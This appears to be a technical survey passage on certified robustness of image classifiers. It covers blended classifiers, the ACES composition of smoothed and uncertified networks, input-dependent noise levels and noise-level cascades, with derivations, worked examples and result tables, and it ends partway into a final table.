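Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the two networks' class probabilities. Let cᵢ and kᵢ be the probabilities that the certification network and the core network give to class i, and let β be the certification network's weight. The blended classifier returns the class with the largest

(1 − β)kᵢ + βcᵢ.

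Suppose β = 0.6 and the core network gives "dog" 98% and "cat" 1%. If the certification network gives "cat" 55% and "dog" 40%, the blend gives "dog" 63% and "cat" 33%, so the final prediction is the core network's "dog". If the certification network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the blend gives "cat" 54% and "dog" 42%, so the final prediction is "cat".

This leads directly to the condition for a certificate. An attacker may be able to do anything to the core network, but the most it can contribute is a lead of 1 for a wrong class, which counts as 1 − β in the blend. If the certification network gives its class y a lead of at least m over every rival, the lead of y in the blend is at least βm − (1 − β). The prediction is therefore safe, leaving ties aside, if throughout the ball

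m ≥ (1 − β)/β.

At β = 0.9 the certification network has to keep a lead of only 0.11. At β = 0.6 it needs 0.67, and at β = 0.5 it needs a lead of 1, which means complete certainty. Below 0.5 no certificate is possible. These limits are exact if one knows nothing about the core network. Bai and colleagues average probabilities rather than raw scores because raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacked core network could outweigh any lead.

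Blending can act as a selector between the two networks, as ACE does. In an extended version, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) replace the core network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the others. This raises natural accuracy and leaves the certificates unchanged, because they don't depend on the core network. The blend then chooses the core network's class exactly when the certification network's top class leads that class by less than (1 − β)/β. ACE selects using the certification network's entropy instead of this lead.

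### The radius of a blend

A certificate for a blend requires a limit on how fast the certification network's lead can shrink. If its probabilities for y and i have Lipschitz constants L_y and L_i, the lead falls by at most L_y + L_i per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore the smallest value, over all rivals i, of

(c_y − c_i − (1 − β)/β)/(L_y + L_i).

This works for any measure of perturbation size, provided that the Lipschitz constants use the same one.

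If the certification network is a smoothed classifier, c_y and c_j are the averages under Gaussian noise of the base classifier's probabilities for the top class and the runner-up. Bai and colleagues prove the ℓ2 radius

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(βc_y) − Φ⁻¹(βc_j + 1 − β)).

They rescale the probabilities so that the required lead becomes an ordinary comparison of two numbers, then apply the Lipschitz property from Salman and colleagues to the rescaled values. The resulting radius is valid but much smaller than necessary, because the Lipschitz property allows for values anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas βc_y never exceeds β. The radius therefore cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(β), even if the smoothed classifier gives a class probability 1.

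Applying the property before the rescaling avoids this loss. After an attack of length r, c_y is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c_y) − r/σ) and c_j is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(c_j) + r/σ), so the blend is safe up to the r at which

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c_y) − r/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(c_j) + r/σ) = (1 − β)/β.

The table compares the three radii for σ = 0.5, c_y = 0.99 and c_j = 0.01. The Lipschitz column uses Salman and colleagues' simple bound of 0.80/σ.

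| Weight β | Lead required | Lipschitz radius | Bai and colleagues' smoothing radius | Radius without the early rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

At β = 0.75, the published smoothing formula certifies less than a third of the smoothed classifier's own radius, although more than four fifths of it can be certified.

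Bai and colleagues blended a smoothed CIFAR-10 network with a 97.25% accurate core network, choosing β so that the blend matched the natural accuracy of a plain smoothed network with less noise. Under the Lipschitz bound, the blend certified more pictures than the plain network at large radii and fewer at small ones. Under their smoothing formula, the plain network certified more. They suggest that smoothed networks often give correct answers with low confidence under large attacks, which would make them poor partners for blending. That may be so, but the smoothing formula is loose and penalises the blend heavily and the plain network not at all, so the comparison is weak evidence about blending itself.

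Bai and colleagues also computed the averages from 10,000 noisy copies without a lower confidence bound, so these radii are estimates and not certificates. Their curves drop suddenly just above radius zero because the core network corrects some of the certification network's mistakes, which raises natural accuracy, but no certificate can cover those corrections.

### Blends that rely on tests

Most published results on blending test the networks against attacks rather than certify them. The robust network in these studies is adversarially trained and has no proven radius. Bai and colleagues first paired two 18-layer networks for CIFAR-10. One was 95.3% accurate on clean images but almost always wrong under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. The other, the robust network, was 83.5% accurate on clean images and 44.2% accurate under attack.

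Blending helps because the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack (median lead 0.933) than when it is wrong on a clean picture (median lead 0.378). A lead of 0.933 satisfies the margin condition for any β above 0.52. If the correct class is the runner-up, a confident core network outweighs a wrong answer with a lead of 0.378 for any β below about 0.72. With β between 0.52 and about 0.72, the blend therefore gets both typical cases right, and one can adjust β without retraining either network.

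In the extended version, called adaptive smoothing, β varies with the input. A mixing network takes features from both classifiers as input and raises β when they show signs of an attack. Bai and colleagues prove that an ideal choice of β would make the blend correct whenever either network is correct. Their proof chooses β according to whether the core network's answer is right, which requires the true label, so it gives no practical method for setting β. The certificates above still apply if β never falls below a fixed limit greater than ½, which then replaces β in the formulas.

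The table gives results under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. *MixedNUTS* (2024) keeps β fixed, without a mixing network, and reshapes the robust network's scores so that its confidence differs more between right and wrong answers.

| Data set | Classifier | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network used for adaptive smoothing | 93.25% | 70.69% |
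| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | *MixedNUTS* | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | *MixedNUTS* | 83.08% | 41.80% |

On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing raised natural accuracy by about ten percentage points over its robust network and lowered accuracy under attack by about four. This trade-off is better than on CIFAR-10, where the robust network was already nearly as accurate as an ordinary one.

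An attacker can also target the mixing network, because lowering β gives the fragile core network more influence over the decision. In a smaller CIFAR-100 test, the robust network alone reached 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues trained one mixing network on attacks that did not target it, and the blend reached only 23.5%. When they trained it on a large part of AutoAttack itself, the figure rose to 32.9%, but natural accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.9%. The blend's robustness therefore depends on which attacks are used to train the mixing network, and without a lower limit on β there is no proof that it withstands other attacks.

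## What does composition achieve with smoothed networks?

ACE certifies its selector and certification network by bound propagation, which limits both to small networks. Smoothing doesn't have this limit, so *Robust and Accurate* keeps ACE's design but smooths both, and calls the result ACES. The core network is still an ordinary network and classifies the picture once, without noise.

### Four possible outcomes

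Each noisy copy of the picture produces two votes. The certification network votes for a class, and the selector votes for one of the two networks. Let p_A be the share of class votes for the leading class A, and p_S the share of selector votes for the leading network. The certification algorithm runs Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY on both votes:

1. Collect both kinds of vote on 100 noisy copies, and take the leading class and the leading network as guesses.
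2. Collect both again on 100,000 fresh copies, and count the votes for each guess.
3. Compute Clopper–Pearson lower bounds L_A and L_S on the two shares, each with failure probability α/2.
4. Return the first outcome in this table whose condition holds.

| Condition | Answer | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| The selector's guess is the certification network, and L_A and L_S are both above ½ | A | σΦ⁻¹(min(L_A, L_S)) |
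| The selector's guess is the core network, and L_S is at least ½ | The core network's class | 0 |
| L_A is at least ½, and the core network also returns A | A | 0 |
| None of the above | None (abstains) | None |

The third outcome is for pictures where the selector's vote is too close to decide. If both networks return A, the answer is A whichever network the selector would choose with unlimited samples. The radius is still zero, because a small attack might change the core network's class and also make the selector choose that network.

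Suppose σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The certification network returns "dog" on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, and the selector chooses the certification network on 95,000. The bounds are L_A = 0.9889 and L_S = 0.9477. The certification network alone could certify "dog" to a distance of 1.14, but ACES returns "dog" with a radius of only 0.81 because the selector's choice is guaranteed only to that distance. Beyond it, an attack might make the selector choose the core network.

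Suppose the selector had instead chosen the certification network on only 50,200 copies of the same picture. That is fewer than the roughly 50,520 votes a guess needs for its bound to exceed ½, so ACES would return "dog" with radius zero if the core network also returned "dog", and abstain if the core network returned "wolf". If the selector had chosen the core network on 95,000 copies, ACES would return "wolf" with radius zero, even though 99% of the certification network's votes are for "dog".

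### Why the smaller share sets the radius

Assume first that we know p_A and p_S exactly and that the selector chooses the certification network. The smoothed selector is a two-class classifier, so by Cohen and colleagues' theorem its choice cannot change within a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_S). By the same theorem, the smoothed certification network returns A everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At any distance below both limits, ACES uses the certification network and that network returns A. Φ⁻¹ increases with its argument, so the smaller limit is

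R = σΦ⁻¹(min(p_A, p_S)).

With sampling, the lower bounds L_A and L_S replace the true shares. Each bound is too high with probability at most α/2, so the chance that either is too high is at most α. This holds even if the two errors are dependent, so the same noisy copies can provide both votes.

The two shares alone don't guarantee a larger radius. If p_S is the smaller share, the selector could be a half-space classifier that switches to the core network just beyond σΦ⁻¹(p_S), where the core network could return any class. If p_A is smaller, the certification network could change its class just beyond σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

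Splitting the failure probability has little effect on the radius. With n unanimous votes, the lower bound is (α/2)^(1/n) instead of α^(1/n). At n = 100,000, this lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.79σ.

*Robust and Accurate* measured the effect on ImageNet by sending every picture to the certification network. Compared with the same kind of network certified on its own, the average certified radius (ACR) fell from 0.806 to 0.800 at σ = 0.5 and from 1.023 to 0.997 at σ = 1.0. The paper attributes both drops to the split, but the split can account for at most 0.010 of the 0.026 drop at σ = 1.0. This is because the split shortens a radius by at most 0.024σ, and only 43.2% of the pictures at σ = 1.0 have a radius that counts towards the average.

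### An error in the prediction algorithm

ACES also has a version of PREDICT, which returns a class without a radius and uses 10,000 noisy copies in the experiments. It should return the core network's class only if the selector's votes favour the core network by a statistically significant margin. The printed algorithm instead returns that class if the core network has more selector votes *or* the vote passes the significance test, so a lead of one vote is enough.

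This breaks the stated guarantee that PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability at most α. A class is wrong here if it differs from the one ACES would return with unlimited samples. Suppose that, with unlimited samples, the selector would choose the certification network 50.1% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 copies, the core network gets more votes about 42% of the time. If the two networks disagree about the class, the printed algorithm then returns the wrong one.

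Replacing "or" with "and" fixes the algorithm and makes it consistent with the certification algorithm, which requires a lower bound of at least ½ before it uses the core network. The error may be only a misprint, and in any case it probably has little effect on the published accuracies, because *Robust and Accurate* reports that the selector's vote is rarely too close to decide. It does not affect the certified radii, which come from the certification algorithm.

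### Selecting by entropy

Most of the experiments use the entropy rule from ACE as the selector and apply it to each noisy copy. The rule chooses the certification network if the entropy of that network's class probabilities is at most a threshold θ. ACES computes the entropy with logarithms to base m, the number of classes, so it lies between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 practically every picture goes to the core network, and at θ = 1 every picture goes to the certification network. On ImageNet, if the certification network splits its probability evenly between two of the 1,000 classes, the entropy is 0.1003, which is just high enough for the selector to choose the core network at θ = 0.1.

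For a given picture, p_S is the share of noisy copies whose entropy is at most θ. The smoothed selector chooses the certification network when the median entropy is below θ, but certifying a large radius requires nearly all the copies to be below it. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires 97.7% of the copies, and a radius of 1.5 requires 99.9%.

The entropy rule needs no extra network or training, and it makes different thresholds easy to try. After running the certification network on 100,000 noisy copies of a picture, one can store the entropies and count how many fall below any θ. The class votes and the core network's answer do not depend on θ, so one set of samples gives the results for every threshold. *Robust and Accurate* evaluated more than 100 thresholds this way. Whoever deploys the system still has to fix θ in advance, because choosing it for each picture after seeing the votes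 would invalidate the proof.

The alternative is a separate selection network, which had worked much better than entropy in ACE. To train one for ACES, *Robust and Accurate* ran the certification network on 1,000 noisy copies of each training picture. It labelled a picture as suitable if the network was right on at least a share η of the copies, with η = 0.5 or 0.95. The selection network had the same architecture and training method as the certification network. The table compares the selectors on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, at two levels of natural accuracy:

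| Selector | Natural accuracy | ACR | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, θ = 0.3 | 94.6% | 0.303 | 29.6% |
| Separate network, η = 0.5 | 95.2% | 0.141 | 14.2% |
| Separate network, η = 0.95 | 95.4% | 0.178 | 17.0% |
| Entropy, θ = 0.4 | 90.4% | 0.358 | 35.8% |
| Separate network, η = 0.5 | 87.2% | 0.301 | 31.0% |
| Separate network, η = 0.95 | 87.4% | 0.295 | 30.0% |

At about 95% natural accuracy, the entropy rule certifies roughly twice as many pictures as either separate network. In the lower half of the table, it is better on every measure.

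*Robust and Accurate* does not explain the reversal. One likely reason is that the entropy comes directly from a network's output, whereas a separate network has to predict from a noisy picture whether that network will classify it correctly. The labels used to train the separate network may also have been too one-sided, because a network is right more often on its training pictures than on new ones. With η = 0.5, all the test pictures went to the certification network at every threshold from 0.3 upwards. In ACE, by contrast, the entropy rule required bounds on the entropy over a whole ball of inputs, and loose bounds would have put it at a disadvantage.

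### Results on ImageNet

The core network on ImageNet was EfficientNet-B7, which is 83.4% accurate on the test pictures used. The certification network was a 50-layer network trained with Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty. These are the results at σ = 0.5:

| θ | Sent to certification network | Natural accuracy | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
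| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 0.530 | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 0.682 | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 0.744 | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| 0.6 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 0.799 | 48.8% | 42.0% | 34.6% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 0.800 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% |

Lowering θ from 1.0 to 0.3 raises natural accuracy by 11.6 percentage points and lowers certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 3.0 points. At θ = 0.1, natural accuracy is within 3.4 points of the core network's, and two thirds of the pictures the certification network can certify at radius 1.0 remain certified.

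This result is mostly due to how the selector chooses pictures. Sending a random 13% of the pictures to the certification network would also give a natural accuracy of 80.0%, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 would be only about 5.5%. Entropy works well because the certification network tends to be confident on the pictures it can certify. At σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the selector's choice is certified to radius 1.0 for 31.8% of the pictures, and ACES classifies 28.2% of all pictures correctly with that radius. So the certification network is right, with a sufficient radius, on about nine in ten of the pictures where the selector's choice is certified to radius 1.0.

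Most of the others are probably pictures that the certification network gets wrong with high confidence. The selector doesn't pass these to the core network, which might have classified them correctly. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) identifies this over-confidence as a major obstacle to selecting networks by confidence. Its system passes uncertain pictures to a smoothed classifier that uses less noise, instead of to an uncertified core network, so those answers can be certified too.

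The training method matters less with composition than for a single network. At σ = 0.5, a certification network trained only with Gaussian augmentation certifies 37.2% of the pictures at radius 1.0, five percentage points fewer than the consistency network. Inside ACES with θ = 0.2, it certifies 28.6% and the natural accuracy is 78.6%, about as good as the consistency network inside ACES with θ = 0.1. A plausible reason is that the certification network now handles only easy pictures, on which both training methods produce nearly unanimous votes.

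All these percentages come from 500 test pictures, every hundredth one in the ImageNet validation set, so a certified accuracy of 28.2% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Certifying and predicting the 500 pictures for all the thresholds took 23.8 hours on one consumer graphics card, or nearly three minutes per picture. The larger core network adds very little to this time because it runs only once per picture. But a picture sent to the core network takes almost as much computation as any other, because the selector first has to run on its noisy copies.

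### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the core network was LaNet, which classified 99.0% of the 500 test images correctly, and the certification networks had 110 layers. The table gives results with consistency training. Rows with θ = 1.0 use only the certification network.

| σ | θ | Natural accuracy | ACR | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 76.0% | 0.535 | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
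| 0.25 | 0.4 | 90.2% | 0.437 | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8% | 0.702 | 49.2% | 33.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 89.4% | 0.534 | 38.2% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 46.4% | 0.763 | 35.0% | 28.2% | 21.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 88.8% | 0.443 | 21.6% | 17.8% | 12.8% |

At about 89% natural accuracy, σ = 0.25 certifies the most pictures at radius 0.5, while σ = 0.5 certifies the most at radii 1.0 and 1.5. So ACES still requires choosing a noise level to suit the attacks one expects. Certifying the 500 pictures takes 10.8 hours.

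The same θ can have very different effects on different networks. At σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.5, the selector sends half the pictures to a certification network trained with MACER, but only 4% to one trained with SmoothAdv. The SmoothAdv network assigns less confident probabilities even when its votes are consistent, so it needs a θ of about 0.9 to receive half the pictures. One therefore has to choose θ by measuring the trade-off for each network.

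*Robust and Accurate* also tested a simpler way to recover natural accuracy, reducing the noise when the network is in use. This barely worked. A SmoothAdv network trained at σ = 1.0 had learned to classify very noisy pictures, and its accuracy fell from 47.4% at that noise level to 43.8% at σ = 0.25. With single networks, each trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness requires training a separate network, while ACES needs only a change of θ.

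### Does composition boost certified radii?

Mueller and colleagues write in their ACE abstract that composition can "boost the certified robustness of any state-of-the-art deep network". The deep network they mean is the core network, which has no certificates, so any certificate is an improvement. But composition cannot increase a radius beyond the certification network's in ACE, and it cannot in ACES either, because σΦ⁻¹(min(p_A, p_S)) is never larger than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

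Composition makes a higher noise level practical. A single network at σ = 1.0 can certify large radii, but it misclassifies more than half of all pictures. In ACES, the core network corrects many of these mistakes. *Robust and Accurate* reports that on ImageNet, ACES with σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.5 certifies 22.6% of pictures at radius 2.0 and has a natural accuracy of 66.8%. The most accurate single consistency network has a natural accuracy of 63.6% and certifies no pictures at that radius.

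That zero exaggerates the contrast, because the single network uses σ = 0.25, and with 100,000 samples no network at that noise level can certify a radius above 0.95. A fairer comparison is with the single consistency network at σ = 1.0, which certifies 24.4% at radius 2.0 but has a natural accuracy of 45.6%. ACES is still impressive by that comparison, with certified accuracy 1.8 points lower and natural accuracy 21.2 points higher.

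Other headline figures are more doubtful. According to *Robust and Accurate*, ACES raises natural accuracy by 15.8 percentage points compared with a single network that has the same ACR, and raises ACR by 0.14 compared with one that is equally accurate. The table shows the classifiers that these figures appear to compare:

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | ACR | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
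| Single network, σ = 0.5 | 57.0% | 0.806 | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 0% | 0% |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.4 | 72.8% | 0.800 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 23.8% | 20.2% | 14.0% |
| ACES, σ = 1.0, θ = 0.6 | 57.8% | 0.941 | 36.8% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 15.8% |

The first two classifiers have almost the same ACR, but at radius 1.0 the single network certifies 42.2% of the pictures and ACES only 28.2%. ACES makes up the difference with very large radii on fewer pictures. Even the third classifier, with a clearly higher ACR, certifies fewer pictures than the single network at every radius up to 1.5. Sun and colleagues object to ACR because it hides such differences.

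Inside ACES, σ = 0.5 is also the better choice for attacks up to size 1.5, and σ = 1.0 is worth using only for larger ones. With σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, ACES certifies 28.2% at radius 1.0, the same as with σ = 1.0 and θ = 0.4, but its natural accuracy is 80.0% instead of 72.8%.

### What inputs sent to the core network lose

When the selector sends a picture to the core network, the answer has radius zero, and the picture loses any certificate that the certification network could have given it. (The published tables count such answers in certified accuracy at radius 0, which is why that figure is 83.4% for the core network alone.) At σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, the certification network alone certifies 51.6% of pictures at radius 0.25, while ACES certifies 33.6%. The 18-point difference also includes pictures that the selector sends to the certification network but that a small attack might move to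 the core network.

These pictures probably lose actual robustness as well, because ordinary networks usually fail even under small attacks, as they did in Lecuyer and colleagues' tests. *Robust and Accurate* reports no attacks on ACES, but when a picture is already assigned to the core network, an attacker only has to fool that network without changing the selector's choice.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the inputs is attacked with perturbations of size 1.0, and an answer under attack counts as right only if it has a certificate of at least that radius, ACES at θ = 0.1 has an accuracy of 80.0 − 51.8q percent and the certification network has an accuracy of 57.2 − 15.0q percent. ACES is better as long as fewer than 62% of the inputs are attacked. If a wrong answer under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, ACES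 is better only when fewer than about 14% are attacked.

Users can also treat a radius of zero from ACES as a warning that the answer carries no guarantee, and have a person or a slower system check it before anyone acts on it. An attacker can force such an answer on some pictures by altering them so that the selector sends them to the core network. But an attack within the certified radius of the original picture cannot change either the selector's choice or the class.

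Composition has less to gain when the smoothed classifier is better. In the ImageNet experiments at σ = 0.5, the core network was 26.2 percentage points more accurate than the certification network. In Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based system, smoothing at the same noise level lowers natural accuracy by only 11.5 points. ACES could use that system as its certification network without any change to the proof, but sending images to the same classifier without noise could recover at most about 11.5 points, unless the smoothed and unsmoothed versions make different mistakes.

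## Can each input have its own noise level?

Nearly all the classifiers described so far use one noise level σ for every input, although the best σ differs from picture to picture. Suppose one picture's class gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25 and 60% at σ = 1.0. Its radius is 0.77 at the lower level and 0.25 at the higher one. If another picture's class gets all 100,000 votes at both levels, its radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 3.81 at σ = 1.0.

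Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried noise levels from 0.125 to 1.0 on each CIFAR-10 test picture and found that the level giving the largest certified radius varied substantially from picture to picture. Jeong and Shin noticed that pictures of ships keep a majority for the correct class at much higher noise levels than most other pictures do, possibly because the sea in the background makes them easy to recognise.

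### Why choosing the best σ breaks the proof

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each input. They start from an ordinary noise level, find which class wins there, and adjust σ by gradient ascent to maximise that class's radius. Like Zhai and colleagues in MACER, they put average class probabilities into the radius formula instead of vote shares. They write each noisy copy as x + σε, where ε has standard deviation 1, so that they can differentiate with respect to σ. They leave the base classifier unchanged. They report that, for networks others had already trained, this raised the best network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

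The radius formula compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of x + δ under the same σ. If the classifier picks a different σ at x + δ, the formula no longer describes the classifier actually in use.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) constructed a counterexample, which also works when the input is a single number. Let f return class 1 between −1 and 1 and class 2 everywhere else. The smoothed classifier first finds the winning class at σ = 0.25, then uses whichever of σ = 0.25 and σ = 4 gives that class the larger radius. At the input 5, class 2 wins. Its radius is 4.0 at σ = 0.25 and 5.3 at σ = 4, so the classifier chooses σ = 4 and certifies class 2 to a distance of 5.3. But at the input 0, which is 5 away, class 1 wins at σ = 0.25. Class 1 gets 20% of the votes at σ = 4, so the classifier keeps σ = 0.25 and returns class 1, which makes the certificate at 5 false.

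If σ were 4 at every input, class 2 would also win at 0 and there would be no contradiction. The certificate is false only because σ differs between the two inputs.

The same example shows that there may be no largest radius. At the input 5, σ = 10 would give a radius of 14.7, and the radius would keep growing with σ because class 1 occupies a bounded region, so its share of the votes shrinks towards zero. The σ that gradient ascent returns then depends on the number and size of its steps.

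### Storing past inputs

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repair it with a memory. The system stores every input it has classified, together with the class and the certified ball. When a new input arrives, the system computes its class and radius as before and then compares them with the stored balls:

- If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different class, the system returns the stored class and shrinks the new ball until it fits inside the stored one.
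- If the new input lies outside that ball but the two balls overlap, the system keeps the new class and shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap.

Certified balls with different classes can then never overlap. Alfarra and colleagues found no such overlap in their experiments, so the memory never had to change a prediction or a radius.

Súkeník and colleagues explain that this lack of overlap is weak evidence, because test pictures are so far apart that even arbitrary radii rarely produce an overlap. One could classify the CIFAR-10 test set with almost no noise, give every picture a radius of 4 or 5, and probably see no overlap either. When the memory is used, it provides the whole guarantee, and the radius formula contributes nothing.

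The order of the inputs also matters. If a system has already processed a clean picture, it must give an altered version inside that picture's stored ball the same class. But an attacker usually sends only the altered version, so the system has no ball stored for the clean picture and chooses a new σ for the altered one. If the system misclassifies the altered version and the clean picture later arrives inside its ball, the system must give the clean picture the same wrong class.

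A similar method, published by Wang and colleagues in 2021, divides the input space into regions as test inputs arrive, uses one σ in each region, and keeps every certified ball inside a single region. It also depends on the order of the inputs. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a face-recognition camera at a secure building would have to keep the same memory for its whole working life, because a restart would leave old answers open to attack. Two phones running the same classifier would have to synchronise their memories, since otherwise an input inside a ball certified by one phone could get a different class from the other.

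### How quickly may σ vary?

A memory would be unnecessary if σ changed slowly enough from one input to the next. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly it must change by repeating the worst-case argument with noise level σ₀ at x and σ₁ at the neighbouring input. When the two noise levels differ, the worst base classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, because the length of the noise now indicates which σ produced it.

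In high dimensions, the length of the noise reveals σ almost perfectly. The noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has a typical length of 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, and at either level the length varies by only about 0.3. Suppose a base classifier returns A if a noisy copy is more than 26.3 away from x, and B otherwise. A gets more than 99.99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, but B does at σ = 0.45, even though x has not changed. The votes at σ = 0.5 therefore guarantee nothing about a neighbour that uses σ = 0.45, however close it is.

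The table gives the lowest ratio σ₁/σ₀ at which a certificate is possible at all:

| Data set | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The permitted relative difference is roughly √(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d), where d is the number of values in the picture, and a similar limit applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. On CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.999, a constant σ certifies a radius of 1.55. If σ varies, no neighbour within the certified radius may use a σ below 0.476, and neighbours at a nonzero distance from x must stay even closer to 0.5. σ therefore cannot be chosen freely from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for each input.

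Súkeník and colleagues also derived a valid certificate for a σ that varies slowly enough, and tested it with a σ that changed by at most 1% or 2% per unit of distance. They used more noise for pictures that were far from their 20 nearest neighbours in the training set, assuming that such pictures are also far from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 this beat constant noise at σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, mainly by softening the sudden drop to zero in certified accuracy caused by the sampling ceiling. At σ = 0.5 it was generally worse, and natural accuracy did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented them from testing it on ImageNet. They concluded that input-dependent noise seemed to have limited potential.

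These limits apply when we know only the votes at x under a single σ and a neighbour uses a different one. We can avoid them in two ways, either by counting the votes at x under every σ that a neighbour might use or by proving that no neighbour uses a different σ.

### A cascade that starts with the most noise

Jeong and Shin's classifier counts the votes under several noise levels in turn, starting with the largest, such as σ = 1.0. If a class gets more than half of the votes, the classifier returns it. If not, it tries σ = 0.5 and then σ = 0.25, and it abstains if no class has a majority at any level. It can use the same diffusion denoiser at every level.

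This is a cascade. The cascades that Mangal and colleagues examined gave false certificates because they did not account for what the earlier stages might do under attack, but Jeong and Shin's radius does.

Suppose the cascade stops at noise level σ_k and returns A. After an attack, it still returns A if two conditions hold. A must keep its majority at σ_k, and no other class may gain a majority at any of the larger noise levels. (If A itself gains a majority at a larger noise level, the cascade stops earlier but returns the same class.) By the Lipschitz property from Salman and colleagues, A keeps its majority up to a distance of σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A). At a larger noise level σ_j, a wrong class y with vote share p_{j,y} reaches at most

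Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{j,y}) + r/σ_j)

after an attack of length r. This stays below ½ as long as r < σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,y}). The certified radius is the smallest of all these distances:

R = min(σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A), min σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − p_{j,y})),

where the inner minimum covers every wrong class y at every noise level above σ_k.

Here is a picture for which the cascade stops at its last stage:

| Noise level | Votes | Safe distance |
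|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 | No majority; every wrong class has at most 0.30 | 1.0 × 0.524 = 0.52 |
| σ = 0.5 | No majority; every wrong class has at most 0.10 | 0.5 × 1.282 = 0.64 |
| σ = 0.25 | A has 0.99 | 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58 |

The last stage alone would certify a radius of 0.58, but the cascade certifies only 0.52. An attack of length 0.55 could raise a wrong class to 51% at σ = 1.0, and the cascade would then return that class without running the stage at σ = 0.25.

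With sampling, the certificate needs a lower bound on p_A and upper bounds on the probabilities of the wrong classes at every earlier stage. Jeong and Shin use Clopper–Pearson for p_A and Goodman's confidence intervals for the wrong classes, and they divide the failure probability α by the number of stages that the cascade has run. The total failure probability can be somewhat above α, because Goodman's intervals are large-sample approximations and the number of stages run depends on the samples. Exact bounds, with α divided by the full number of stages in the cascade, would fix both problems and probably change the radii very little.

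A bigger weakness is that the rule accepts any majority at a large σ, even if a smaller σ would give a larger radius. If A gets 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and 99% at σ = 0.25, the cascade stops immediately at σ = 1.0 with a radius of 0.25, although σ = 0.25 would give a larger one.

In an appendix, Jeong and Shin show that one can choose the σ with the largest radius after all, if one counts the votes at every noise level. Each class gets a score of σΦ⁻¹(p) at each σ, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score at any σ. No score can change by more than the length of the attack, so the answer is safe up to half the difference between A's highest score and the highest score of any wrong class. In the example with 60% and 99%, A's highest score is 0.58, at σ = 0.25. A wrong class scores at most −0.25, because it has no more than 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0. The certified radius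 is therefore (0.58 + 0.25)/2 = 0.42, an improvement on 0.25. This method needs a full set of samples at every noise level for every input, whereas the cascade often stops early and took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10.

### What the cascade achieves

Jeong and Shin tested the cascade on ImageNet with a public diffusion denoiser and 10,000 samples per noise level. The last row uses a denoiser that they had fine-tuned:

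| Classifier | Natural accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
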